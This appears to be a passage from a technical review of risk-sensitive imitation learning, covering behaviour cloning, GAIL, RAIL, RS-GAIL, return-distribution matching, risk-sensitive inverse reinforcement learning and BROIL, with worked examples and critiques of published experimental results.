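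*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) says that when states and actions are discrete, the performance loss from plain behavior cloning grows at most quadratically with the number of steps. It also cites a 2024 result by Dylan Foster and colleagues in which a different training loss removes the harmful dependence on the number of steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor torques, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the controlled system is stable.

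In the 100-step example, about 90.5 percent of runs contain no mistake, so all the lost steps fall in the other 9.5 percent. The worst tenth of runs therefore consists almost entirely of failures, and compounding error affects CVaR much more than the mean.

Cloning also can't teach a response that the demonstrations don't contain. If a hazard comes up on one trip in a hundred, there is a 78 percent chance that 25 recorded trips won't include it. If they don't, the policy's response to the hazard depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

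### Matching the expert's overall behaviour

Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, compares the agent's occupancy measure with the expert's. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The policy's average return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of this weighted frequency times the reward. An agent with the same occupancy measure as the expert therefore gets the same average return, whatever the reward function is.

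An exact match would be a poor target when demonstrations are few, because the agent would have to avoid every state and action that happens to be missing from them. GAIL instead measures the difference with a classifier D, a neural network that receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the agent. The objective is

min over π max over D of { E_agent[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − H(π) }.

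The classifier is trained to give high values to the agent's state-action pairs and low values to the expert's. The policy is trained to produce pairs that look like the expert's, with −log D(s, a) as its reward. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which rewards varied actions.

For a fixed policy, the best classifier gives each pair the value D = d/(d + d′), where d is the pair's frequency under the agent and d′ its frequency under the expert. If the agent brakes at a corner three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 there and the reward is 0.29. If it brakes a third as often, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39, so the agent learns to brake there more. Once the two behave alike, D is 0.5 everywhere and the classifier does no better than chance.

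GAIL alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy, using TRPO for the policy. Unlike cloning, it requires the agent to act in the environment or a simulator, so the agent experiences the consequences of its mistakes and can learn to return to familiar states. This keeps errors from compounding.

### Similar on average, different in the tail

The occupancy measure contains only average frequencies, so it doesn't show whether bad steps are spread evenly over many trajectories or concentrated in a few. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that policies with similar occupancy measures can differ greatly in risk. When the Wasserstein distance between the agent's and expert's occupancy measures is at most δ, the agent's and expert's CVaRs can still differ by δ/α in the worst case. The Wasserstein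 distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose that in a one-step task the expert always returns 10, and the agent does the same except in 5 percent of trials, when it crashes and returns −50. Their average returns differ by 3. The Wasserstein distance between their return distributions is also 3, because 5 percent of the probability has to move 60 points. At α = 0.1, CVaR is the average of the worst 10 percent of returns, which is 10 for the expert and −20 for the agent. The gap is 30, which equals the distance of 3 divided by α.

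The theorem covers the worst case over tasks and reward functions, so only experiments can show whether GAIL policies have such tails in practice. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) recorded 250 trajectories each from the expert and a GAIL policy in two simulated tasks, Hopper and Humanoid, and found more very bad trajectories under GAIL. To reduce these, they add a CVaR term to GAIL's objective.

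### RAIL

RAIL can't use the CVaR of the true return, because the learner doesn't know the reward. It uses the CVaR of a learned return Ĝ instead. This is the discounted sum of learned rewards, which are higher where the classifier finds the agent's behaviour more like the expert's. In terms of returns, the objective is

min over π max over D of { GAIL's objective − λ × CVaR at α of Ĝ },

where λ sets the weight of the new term. CVaR is written with Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold y, so each round of training has three updates after the agent has run its current policy:

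1. *The classifier* takes a gradient step that separates the agent's pairs from the expert's and lowers the learned return of the agent's worst trajectories.
2. *The policy* takes a TRPO step that combines GAIL's gradient with a CVaR policy gradient that uses y as its estimate of the VaR.
3. *The threshold* y rises if fewer than a fraction α of trajectories fall below it, and falls if more do.

Santara and colleagues give the threshold y a learning rate of 0.01. At α = 0.1, a single step can raise y by at most 0.01 and lower it by at most 0.09. Training lasts 500 rounds or fewer on four of the five tasks. If each round makes one step and y starts far too low, then for most of the training no trajectory falls below y and the CVaR term has no effect on the policy. The method therefore depends on a sensible starting value for y.

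The five tasks are simulated robots in MuJoCo. Reacher moves an arm to a target, and the others walk, run or hop. The experts were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained on the true rewards. Santara and colleagues chose λ separately for each task, between 0.25 and 0.75, and kept Ho and Ermon's settings for everything else. They then evaluated the finished policies by their true returns, which gave these CVaRs at α = 0.1:

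| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 18 | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3357 | 2221 | 2946 |
| Hopper | 25 | 2675 | 1348 | 3728 |
| Walker | 25 | 2311 | 3359 | 3940 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 4591 | 1299 | 4640 |

RAIL had a higher CVaR than GAIL in every task. In Humanoid, its CVaR was more than three times GAIL's and reached the expert's level, and in Reacher it closed a little over half of the gap between GAIL and the expert. But in Walker, even GAIL's CVaR was about 1,000 points higher than the expert's.

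Each figure comes from 50 trajectories, so at α = 0.1 it is the average of the worst five or so. In Humanoid, one more or one fewer complete failure among those five would change the CVaR by nearly 2,000 points, so RAIL's 49-point lead over the expert is meaningless. In Hopper, two bad runs by the expert would be enough to explain RAIL's apparent lead of about 1,050.

Even the large gap to GAIL is less certain than it looks. About six of GAIL's 50 Humanoid runs returned 2641 or less, since that was its VaR, compared with 9840 for the expert. If a failed run earns about 1,000 points and a good one about 9,900, the expert's CVaR and RAIL's each correspond to three failures. GAIL's VaR and CVaR are consistent with exactly six, though it may have failed far more often. A split of six to three would be weak evidence of a difference, because if two policies are equally likely to fail and have nine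 failures between them, a given one has six or more about a quarter of the time. The 250-trajectory comparison is better evidence that GAIL failed more often than the expert, but it doesn't include RAIL.

Santara and colleagues also claim that RAIL converges almost as fast as GAIL, and sometimes faster, based on curves of average return during training, smoothed over 21 rounds. The curves show that the CVaR term did not noticeably slow improvement in the average, but they don't show how long the tail took to improve. The claim that RAIL scales to large problems is based on Humanoid, a simulated task with 376 observed quantities, 17 controls and no camera. Humanoid is larger than the tasks in most CVaR experiments. RAIL agents must also act during training, so they may fail many times before training produces a safer policy.

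### RS-GAIL

Lacotte and colleagues instead aim for an agent that earns the highest average return it can, provided that its CVaR is at least as high as the expert's. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this constraint into a penalty on any shortfall in CVaR. The reward is unknown, so the comparison with the expert has to hold for the worst reward function the classifier can find.

The resulting method, RS-GAIL, uses CVaR's reweighting form. Each permitted reweighting of the agent's trajectories gives its own occupancy measure. The collection of all these measures describes the agent's risk, and the expert has a corresponding collection. RS-GAIL then minimises

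max over d of min over d′ of JS(d, d′),

where d is one of the agent's reweighted occupancy measures, d′ is one of the expert's, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. For every bad selection of the agent's trajectories, there should be an equally bad selection of the expert's that looks similar.

Training resembles GAIL's, except that it gives extra weight to the worst trajectories when updating the classifier and the policy. For the classifier, this applies to both the agent's trajectories and the expert's. Lacotte and colleagues try a grid of values for λ and also derive a version that uses the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

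### The dispute over RAIL

Lacotte and colleagues raise four objections to RAIL. The most fundamental is that it does not account for the expert's risk, because it reweights the agent's behaviour but compares it with the expert's unweighted behaviour.

Suppose the expert takes the delivery robot's short route and crashes on 5 percent of trips, and the agent copies it exactly. At α = 0.1, reweighting can raise the agent's crash rate to 50 percent. RAIL's CVaR term compares this with the expert's original 5 percent, so it penalises even a perfect copy. RS-GAIL can reweight the expert's trips in the same way, which removes the difference.

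This is partly a disagreement about goals, because Santara and colleagues say they want to reduce tail risk whatever the expert's attitude to risk. An owner whose expert crashes on one trip in twenty may prefer RAIL's bias towards fewer crashes to a faithful copy. But the classifier doesn't measure harm, so RAIL also discourages a harmless detour that the expert takes on one trip in twenty.

RS-GAIL also needs enough demonstrations to show the expert's worst outcomes. At α = 0.1, only two or three of the 25 demonstrations that RAIL used for Hopper would come from the worst tenth. RAIL needs only the expert's average behaviour, which is easier to estimate.

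Lacotte and colleagues also object that the same GAIL code did not give them the poor VaR or CVaR that RAIL was meant to fix. Their third objection is that the MuJoCo tasks have deterministic dynamics, which they think makes this result unsurprising. The only randomness they see comes from the policy, which draws each action from a normal distribution. Always taking the mean action would remove most of it. The tasks are therefore a weak test of protection against chance events in the environment.

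The last objection is to a formula in RAIL's appendix for the gradient used to train the classifier. The gradient should add up, over all steps of each bad trajectory, how a change in the classifier would alter the reward at that step. The published formula replaces part of this sum with a number that depends only on the trajectory's length, so it does not account for which states and actions made the trajectory bad. Lacotte and colleagues rightly say that it "does not seem to be correct", and they fixed it in the version of RAIL they tested. The mistake affected RAIL's original results only if the code followed the printed formula.

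### How RS-GAIL performed

Lacotte and colleagues added randomness to four tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a push in one direction has a random strength 20 percent of the time. In Pendulum, the motor's torque is too strong 20 percent of the time. In Hopper and Walker, the reward at each step is multiplied by a random number, which tends to be larger in situations where the expert spends little time.

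Lacotte and colleagues gave every method 100 expert trajectories to provide enough data on the tail, whereas most of GAIL's experiments used between 1 and 20. They trained RAIL and RS-GAIL with plain GAIL for the first 100 rounds to keep them from getting stuck. After training, they continued for another 100 rounds and ran the policy from each of these rounds 300 times. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

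The score is the mean plus a multiple of the CVaR at α = 0.3. The multiple is 0.5 in CartPole and Pendulum and 0.05 in Hopper and Walker. Each cell below gives two averages, the first over the last 100 policies and the second over the best 10 of them, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 479 | 350 ± 31 / 451 ± 6 | 398 ± 11 / 434 ± 21 | 425 ± 11 / 465 ± 6 |
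| Pendulum | −362 | −1656 ± 63 / −1362 ± 68 | −1973 ± 106 / −1629 ± 188 | −1616 ± 109 / −1023 ± 138 |
| Hopper | 6375 | 5673 ± 202 / 6011 ± 156 | 5895 ± 231 / 6340 ± 64 | 5882 ± 209 / 6325 ± 55 |
| Walker | 7973 | 6809 ± 269 / 7527 ± 230 | 7194 ± 251 / 7714 ± 72 | 7226 ± 239 / 7953 ± 70 |

Lacotte and colleagues conclude that RS-GAIL does best on the risk-sensitive measures, but that its advantage is statistically significant only when they average the best 10 policies. In CartPole, RS-GAIL's interval lies above both others even over all 100 policies, so their conclusion is too cautious there. RAIL scores slightly higher than RS-GAIL on both averages in Hopper, where the conclusion is too generous to RS-GAIL. In Pendulum, RAIL did worse than plain GAIL over the last 100 policies, and no method came close to the expert.

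A real imitation learner also couldn't obtain the best-10 results, because choosing the best policies requires the true reward, which the learner doesn't have. Lacotte and colleagues chose the ten policies separately for each measure, so the best mean and the best CVaR for a method may belong to different policies.

The Hopper and Walker results are weak evidence about risk aversion. The score gives the CVaR a weight of only 0.05, so the worst trajectories count at most 11 percent more than they would in a plain average. The added noise isn't very dangerous either. Rewards in these tasks are mostly positive and the random multiplier is never negative, so unusual situations bring higher rewards on average and roughly zero at worst. If each step has its own multiplier, the noise also largely averages out over hundreds of steps. The expert's 30th percentile is higher than its mean in both tasks,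 which suggests that a few failed runs, rather than the noise, produce most of the tail.

GAIL can produce a much worse tail than its average suggests, and in these experiments it did so most clearly in CartPole, where chance affected the movement itself. Over the last 100 policies, GAIL's mean in Hopper is 668 points below the expert's and its CVaR is 677 points below. In Walker, the gaps are 1109 and 1099. In both tasks, GAIL is worse than the expert by about the same amount across the distribution. In CartPole, its mean is only 37 points below the expert's, but its CVaR is 185 points below. RS-GAIL raised the CVaR in CartPole from 109 to 208 and the mean from 296 to 319.

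Lacotte and colleagues tested the Wasserstein version only in CartPole. It scored 312, compared with 290 for a Wasserstein version of GAIL, but both did worse than the methods in the table. The researchers suspect that their networks were too small for this approach.

### Matching the whole distribution of returns

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, criticise RAIL and RS-GAIL for using only the mean and the CVaR at one α, which capture a narrow part of the expert's attitude to risk. Both methods also learn policies that depend only on the current state, while a risk-averse expert may respond to what has happened so far.

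The coin example from the discussion of augmented states shows how ignoring the past can make the worst outcomes worse. Suppose the expert follows the best plan at α = 0.75, gambling after a 0 and taking the sure 4 after a 10. If both coin results lead to the same state, the expert gambles there in half the demonstrations. A cloned policy that sees only the state will gamble half the time whatever the coin result. It has the same occupancy measure and the same average return of 9.5 as the expert, but its CVaR at α = 0.75 is 7 instead of 8, and more demonstrations would not fix this.

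Lazzati and Metelli instead ask the agent to match the expert's entire distribution of returns. If the two distributions are within a Wasserstein distance ε, the means differ by at most ε and the CVaRs by at most ε/α, for every α at once. They assume at first that the reward is known, and give two algorithms:

- *RS-BC* is behavioural cloning with an augmented state. It counts how often the expert took each action in each state after collecting each amount of reward, rounded to a grid. In the coin example, it would learn to gamble only after a 0.
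- *RS-KT* also requires the transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's distribution of returns from the demonstrations, then uses a linear program to find the policy whose distribution is closest.

RS-KT needs on the order of H²/ε² demonstrations for a task with H steps, regardless of the number of states and actions. Guaranteeing a fixed accuracy in CVaR this way requires ε to shrink in proportion to α, so going from the mean (α = 1) to α = 0.05 multiplies the number of demonstrations by 400. The bound for RS-BC is much larger because it scales with H⁶/ε³ and also grows with the number of states and actions.

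Lazzati and Metelli tested the algorithms on 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps, using experts whose actions depended on the past. With 20 demonstrations, the average distance from the expert's distribution was 0.081 for RS-BC and 0.099 for ordinary cloning. With 10,000, it was 0.005 for RS-BC and 0.068 for cloning. When the expert's actions depended only on the current state, ordinary cloning was slightly better because it had fewer cases to learn. With 300 states, both methods remained far from the expert even after 10,000 demonstrations.

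If the reward is unknown, the agent has to match the expert for every possible reward function. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of demonstrations needed is still polynomial in the size of the problem when the transition probabilities are known. Their proof assumes that a difficult optimisation problem can be solved, but they have no practical algorithm for it. They also leave large or continuous environments and real data to future work. An agent that matched the expert perfectly would still fail as often as the expert, so matching protects only against failures that imitation adds.

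### Diffusion and flow policies

Many recent robots learn from demonstrations with generative policies. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random noise and turn it, in small steps, into an action or a sequence of actions. They can represent several good responses to the same situation. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, such a policy can learn both options, whereas a simpler network may average them and drive into the obstacle.

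Very little work combines these policies with a measure of tail risk. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) calls discussion of policy failures in imitation learning "nascent". As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a method that trains a diffusion or flow policy from demonstrations alone to maximise CVaR. Researchers have mostly tried to make these policies safer in other ways.

*TAIL-Safe* adds a monitor to an already trained policy. The monitor scores each state-action pair on three general signs of imminent failure, and these scores mark out the region from which the policy is likely to succeed. It learns the scores in a realistic visual reconstruction of the scene. *Towards Safe Imitation Learning via Potential Field-Guided Flow Matching* (2025) learns a flow-matching policy and a potential field from the same demonstrations, and combines them when the robot acts. The potential field represents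 the constraints the expert respected. Because it comes only from the demonstrations, it may miss a hazard that the expert never had to avoid. Neither approach is designed to control the average of the worst fraction α of trajectories.

*RAMAC* (2025) trains a diffusion or flow policy with CVaR, but it is an offline reinforcement learning method and needs recorded rewards. The policy is trained to maximise a distributional critic's estimate of CVaR plus a cloning term that keeps it close to the recorded actions. RAMAC applies CVaR at the same α in every state, so it has the inconsistency that Lim and Malik found.

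*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes an existing flow model to improve the CVaR of a given reward, with nearly the same amount of computation as improving the average. It focuses on improving the best outcomes, to help with discovery, but the method can also be used to avoid the worst ones. Applying it to a robot's policy would still require a reward for each trajectory, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

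## What if the expert's goal or attitude to risk is unknown?

Demonstrations record what an expert did but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. The agent can then use that reward to plan in states the expert never visited, for which a cloned policy has no training examples.

Infinitely many reward functions usually fit the same expert demonstrations, as *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) notes. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Most methods for inferring the reward also assume that the expert maximises the average return, so they have to attribute any caution to the reward rather than to the expert's attitude to risk.

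### One choice, two explanations

Suppose an expert always sends the delivery robot along the long route, which returns 6, rather than the short one. A risk-neutral expert would do this if a crash returned less than −70, but an expert who maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 would do it even if a crash returned −50.

More choices of the same kind may not settle the matter. If a route returns 10 except for a crash with probability p, and p is at most 0.1, the cautious expert values it at

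10 − 60p/0.1 = 10 − 600p.

A risk-neutral expert for whom a crash returns −590 also values the route at 10 − 600p. The two experts therefore value every such route equally, and no number of demonstrations can tell them apart.

The two experts disagree about other risks. Suppose a road has no crashes, but roadworks reduce the return from 10 to 0 on one trip in five. The risk-neutral expert prefers this road to the long route because its average return is 8. The cautious expert does not, because the road's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.

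The wrong explanation can also make a learner too cautious. The expert in this example accepts crash probabilities of up to one in 150. A learner that infers a crash return of −590 and then maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 would count the expert's caution twice and reject any route that crashes more than once in 1,500 trips.

### Inferring the attitude to risk

One response is to estimate the expert's risk measure as well as the reward. Anirudha Majumdar and co-authors published a first version in 2017. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues extended it to longer plans and tested it on human drivers in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017).

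They assume that the expert uses some coherent risk measure, without saying which. Every such measure equals the lowest average return over a set P of probability distributions, as in the reweighting form of CVaR. If q(j) is the probability of outcome j, the expert chooses the action u that achieves

max over u of min over q in P of Σ q(j) × return(u, j).

The expert is risk-neutral if P contains only the true distribution, and plans for the worst case if P contains every distribution. Learning the expert's attitude to risk therefore means learning P.

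This model also covers people's dislike of unknown probabilities. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins. No single estimate of the unknown mix explains both preferences, but a set of possible mixes does.

Each observed action rules out part of the possible range of P. Suppose a driver chooses a gap u between 0 and 10 behind another car. The return is −(10 − u)² if the car in front brakes and −u² if it does not. A driver who was sure that braking had probability q would choose u = 10q.

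The driver leaves a gap of 6. Only q = 0.6 makes this the best choice, and the average return is then −24. The driver's action must be a best reply to the worst distribution in P, so no distribution in P can give a gap of 6 an average return below −24. The average return at that gap is −36 + 20q, so q is at least 0.6 throughout P.

The same driver leaves a gap of 8 on an icy road, where braking by the car ahead adds a further penalty of 100 whatever the gap. The same reasoning now gives an upper limit of 0.8, so the driver acts as if the probability of braking were between 0.6 and 0.8.

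With more than two outcomes, many distributions can make an action optimal. A linear program finds the one that gives the action the lowest average return, and that average is the new limit on P. Singh and colleagues prove that the estimated set always contains the true set. With enough varied demonstrations, the estimated set also predicts the expert's actions exactly, if each outcome's cost is strictly convex in the action. In a simulated problem with three outcomes, the estimate came close to the true set after about 20 demonstrations.

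If the reward is unknown too, the method treats each product of a probability and a reward weight as a single unknown. These products are enough to predict actions. Separating them into probabilities and weights is harder because, as in the robot example, a choice may depend only on the product of the two. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the separate estimates of the reward weights agree. In a test with 200 demonstrated actions, these estimates clustered near the true weights.

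This calculation becomes intractable for longer plans, because the observer sees how the expert reacted to what happened but not how the expert planned to react to other outcomes. Singh and colleagues therefore fix the directions of the flat faces that bound P, then choose the face positions and reward weights that make the observed actions most probable. This version reapplies the risk measure at each stage, as nested CVaR does, and lacks the guarantees of the simpler version.

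### The driving study

Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car, and had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car did nothing, accelerated or slowed down, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to provide training data and another to test the predictions.

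Singh and colleagues compared their model with a risk-neutral one that had the same reward features and used the true probabilities. Their model reduced the error in the predicted distance between the cars for all ten drivers, by 2.6 to 22.0 percent, with an average of 10.6 percent.

The gain was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. This driver's estimated set gave the slowing-down manoeuvre a probability of roughly 0.5 to 0.85, above the true value of 0.3. The gain was smallest for a driver who stayed about three car lengths behind and whose estimated set showed no clear bias.

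The two models inferred nearly the same reward weights for the most cautious driver, so adjusting the weights could not replace the risk measure in this case. When the cars were close together, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that this driver would brake, with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted movements that would have brought the cars closer. The risk-sensitive model made its worst errors when the cars were far apart.

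The study shows that the extra flexibility improves predictions on new data, but it doesn't show that risk aversion is the cause. A risk-neutral driver who overestimated the chance of braking would also keep a long distance, and nobody had told the drivers the true probabilities. The set of distributions estimated for another participant gave slowing down a very low probability, which is hard to interpret as fear of a collision. A risk-neutral model with fitted probabilities would have been a better comparison, because it could show whether explaining the drivers' behaviour requires a set of distributions or just a different single one.

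### Assuming the attitude and inferring a random reward

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the attitude to risk in advance and learn a distribution of rewards for each state and action from a fixed set of demonstrations. By contrast, the main version of Lazzati and Metelli's return matching takes the reward as known.

The method looks for rewards under which the expert's returns dominate the learner's at every quantile. It measures any violation by

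the integral of max(q_L(p) − q_E(p), 0) from p = 0 to p = 1,

where q_L and q_E are the quantiles of the learner's and the expert's returns. If the expert takes the long route and the learner the short one, the learner's quantile is 4 points higher at 95 percent of levels, so the violation is 3.8. Training alternates between changing the reward distribution to reduce this number and improving the policy's risk measure, which in the main experiments is CVaR at α = 0.05. The convergence proof uses a nested form of the measure.

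In a small grid, a risk-averse agent chose between a reliable goal and one with a random reward of mean 1 and variance 1. It went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. Wu and colleagues' method recovered the higher variance at the random goal, while a Bayesian method that matched only average returns did not. But a lower average reward at the random goal would also explain the agent's choices. Wu and colleagues can attribute the choices to variance because they assume the expert is risk-averse. They acknowledge that they cannot recover a unique true reward.

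They also tested the method on simulated robots whose rewards included random penalties, using ten demonstrations from a CVaR-trained expert. The method's average return in HalfCheetah was 3469, compared with 3540 for the expert and 2828 for behavioural cloning. In Hopper, the three figures were 886, 892 and 346. The method therefore imitated the expert well on average, but these figures do not measure how bad the worst runs were.

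In recordings of freely moving mice, the average inferred reward correlated weakly with measured dopamine (about 0.3), which is some outside evidence that the inferred rewards are meaningful. Wu and colleagues leave it to future work to learn the risk measure from demonstrations. They report that the choice of measure matters little if it is not too far from the expert's own attitude to risk.

### Playing against the worst reward

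A learner can also leave the question open and choose a policy that does well under every plausible reward. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), treat this as a game. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The apprentice chooses a policy π, and an opponent then chooses the weights w that make the apprentice look worst relative to the expert:

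max over π of min over w of { w·μ(π) − w·μ_E }.

Here μ(π) lists the average discounted total of each feature under the apprentice's policy, and μ_E lists the same totals for the expert. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The value of this game is never negative because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent moves first, and the apprentice then knows the reward and can do at least as well as the expert. The algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, raises the weights of the features on which that policy does badly, and repeats. It outputs a random draw from the policies found along the way. The guarantee applies to the average over this draw, so it provides little information about the tail.

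In a toy driving game, one expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. An earlier algorithm that matches the expert's features reproduced the expert's 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions, both with this expert and with no expert.

The improvement came from the designers specifying in advance that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. If no feature is known to be good or bad, the learner can include each one with both a positive and a negative sign. The value of the game then falls to zero and the algorithm only imitates the expert.

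*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* adapts a similar method to learning from examples of correct answers. It assumes the learner knows a class of possible rewards, each specifying which answers are correct. The number of examples the learner needs grows only logarithmically with the size of that class.

### Weighing rewards by their probability

A worst-case learner plans for the worst possible reward function, however unlikely it is. For example, Brown and colleagues describe a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. Their method, Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), weights the possible reward functions by their probability.

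It starts from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a higher probability to rewards that make the demonstrated actions look good, while allowing for occasional mistakes. The result is a posterior distribution over rewards R. BROIL then maximises the mean-CVaR objective

λ × E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR at α of ρ(π, R),

where ρ(π, R) is the policy's average return if R is the true reward. Both terms range over the possible rewards. At λ = 1 only the mean counts, and at λ = 0 only the CVaR.

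Suppose the delivery robot has seen demonstrations only on paved roads and could save time by crossing a lawn. Three rewards fit the demonstrations. Driving on grass is harmless under reward A (probability 0.6), a slight nuisance under B (0.3), and seriously damaging under C (0.1).

| Policy | A (0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 12 | 8 | −20 | 7.6 | −6 |
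| Cut one corner | 9 | 7 | −2 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Stay on the road | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that uses only the most probable reward crosses the lawn, and so does one that averages over all three possible rewards. A worst-case learner stays on the road. BROIL stays on the road if λ is below about 0.52, cuts the corner between 0.52 and 0.97, and crosses the lawn above 0.97. Cutting the corner lowers the mean by only 0.3 points and avoids most of the possible damage.

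When the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds the best policy. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

Another version measures each policy's return relative to the expert's under the same reward. The two versions can produce different policies. In a small grid, the demonstration crossed only white cells, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. At λ = 0, the relative version avoided red cells completely, while the original version took a short cut through one, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the short cut crossed fewer of them.

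Both versions did better than a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one. But Brown and colleagues judged all the policies by the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the comparison favoured BROIL and did not test whether the posterior was right.

### Safe in one sense and not in the other

CVaR over possible reward functions protects against misunderstanding the expert's goal, while CVaR over trajectories, which RAIL and RS-GAIL use, protects against bad luck. A policy can have either protection without the other.

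If the robot knows the reward exactly, BROIL's CVaR equals the ordinary average at every α, because only one reward is possible. The robot therefore takes the short route despite its crashes. Conversely, CVaR over trajectories misses the risk of crossing the lawn when the reward is uncertain. If chance plays no part in the crossing, every trip returns 12 under reward A, so the CVaR over trajectories is also 12. But if C is the true reward, every trip returns −20.

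Randomising also affects the two measures differently. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. Turning left returns 10 under one and 0 under the other, and turning right does the reverse. At α = 0.5, either turn has a CVaR over rewards of 0. Choosing by coin toss gives an average return of 5 under both rewards, which raises this CVaR to 5. But half of all trips still return 0, so the CVaR over trajectories is 0 even when the reward is known.

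This explains a result in Brown and colleagues' machine-maintenance example, where the costs of replacing parts and of letting a machine age were both uncertain. At λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and replaced them at random in two of the younger age groups. Randomising spreads the owner's exposure over both possible mistakes, which makes sense for a large number of machines but helps less with only one.

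### Learning with a policy gradient

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to continuous actions and unknown transition probabilities. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under every candidate reward, and average the scores for each reward.
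3. Find the VaR of these averages, and give extra weight to the rewards at or below it.
4. Take an ordinary policy-gradient step with the weighted combination of rewards.

The method selects among rewards instead of trajectories, so every trajectory contributes to the update. This avoids the main waste of the CVaR policy gradient. Scoring a trajectory under another reward takes computation but no further experience.

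The published weights are inexact when there are few candidate rewards. For the policy that crosses the lawn, the worst fifth consists of C and a third of B's probability, so B and C should each get a weight of 0.5 at λ = 0. The formula counts all of B's probability, which gives B a weight of 1.5. With hundreds of equally likely rewards, the error would be small.

In a navigation task with a known distribution over rewards, crossing a grey region was worth 5 points on average but carried a 5 percent chance of losing 500. As λ fell, the robot increasingly went around it. At λ = 0 training became unstable, and the policy had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2.

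Javed and colleagues then inferred rewards from people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, and it learns from three pairs. In Reacher, an arm should reach a target, and it learns from five pairs, none of which shows the arm entering a region of unknown value. The table gives averages per test episode.

| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Reacher: steps on target | Reacher: steps in unknown region |
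|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Mean-CVaR over rewards | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The comparison with the mean reward is the most informative because both methods used the same type of posterior. In Reacher, hedging kept the arm out of the unknown region without a visible loss on the target. In TrashBot, hedging also led the robot to collect far more rubbish. The mean reward valued being in the white area about as much as collecting rubbish, so a robot optimising it gained little by collecting any. Many of the candidate rewards penalised the white area, and the way to do well under those too was to collect rubbish.

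Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's poor results to its use of CVaR over trajectories for a single learned reward. That may be part of the reason, but GAIL, which does not use CVaR, did about as badly. Both methods also had less information, because they received only the better demonstration from each pair.

The TrashBot result and Javed and colleagues' result in the Atari game Boxing both use the best λ they tried, which was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing. A learner that does not know the true reward cannot choose λ this way. In Boxing, their method scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7, but with only three seeds.

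Hedging also protects only against rewards that the posterior includes. Wu and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods still evaluate the expert by expected returns. If the demonstrations come from the cautious expert in the robot example, such a method may assign high probability to a crash returning −590, and taking the CVaR over its posterior will not correct the mistake. Asking a person to compare finished trajectories avoids this confusion, because the outcomes are already known. But a ranking shows only that a crash is worse than a slow trip, and the learner needs further assumptions to infer how much worse.

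## How much average performance does protection against bad outcomes cost?

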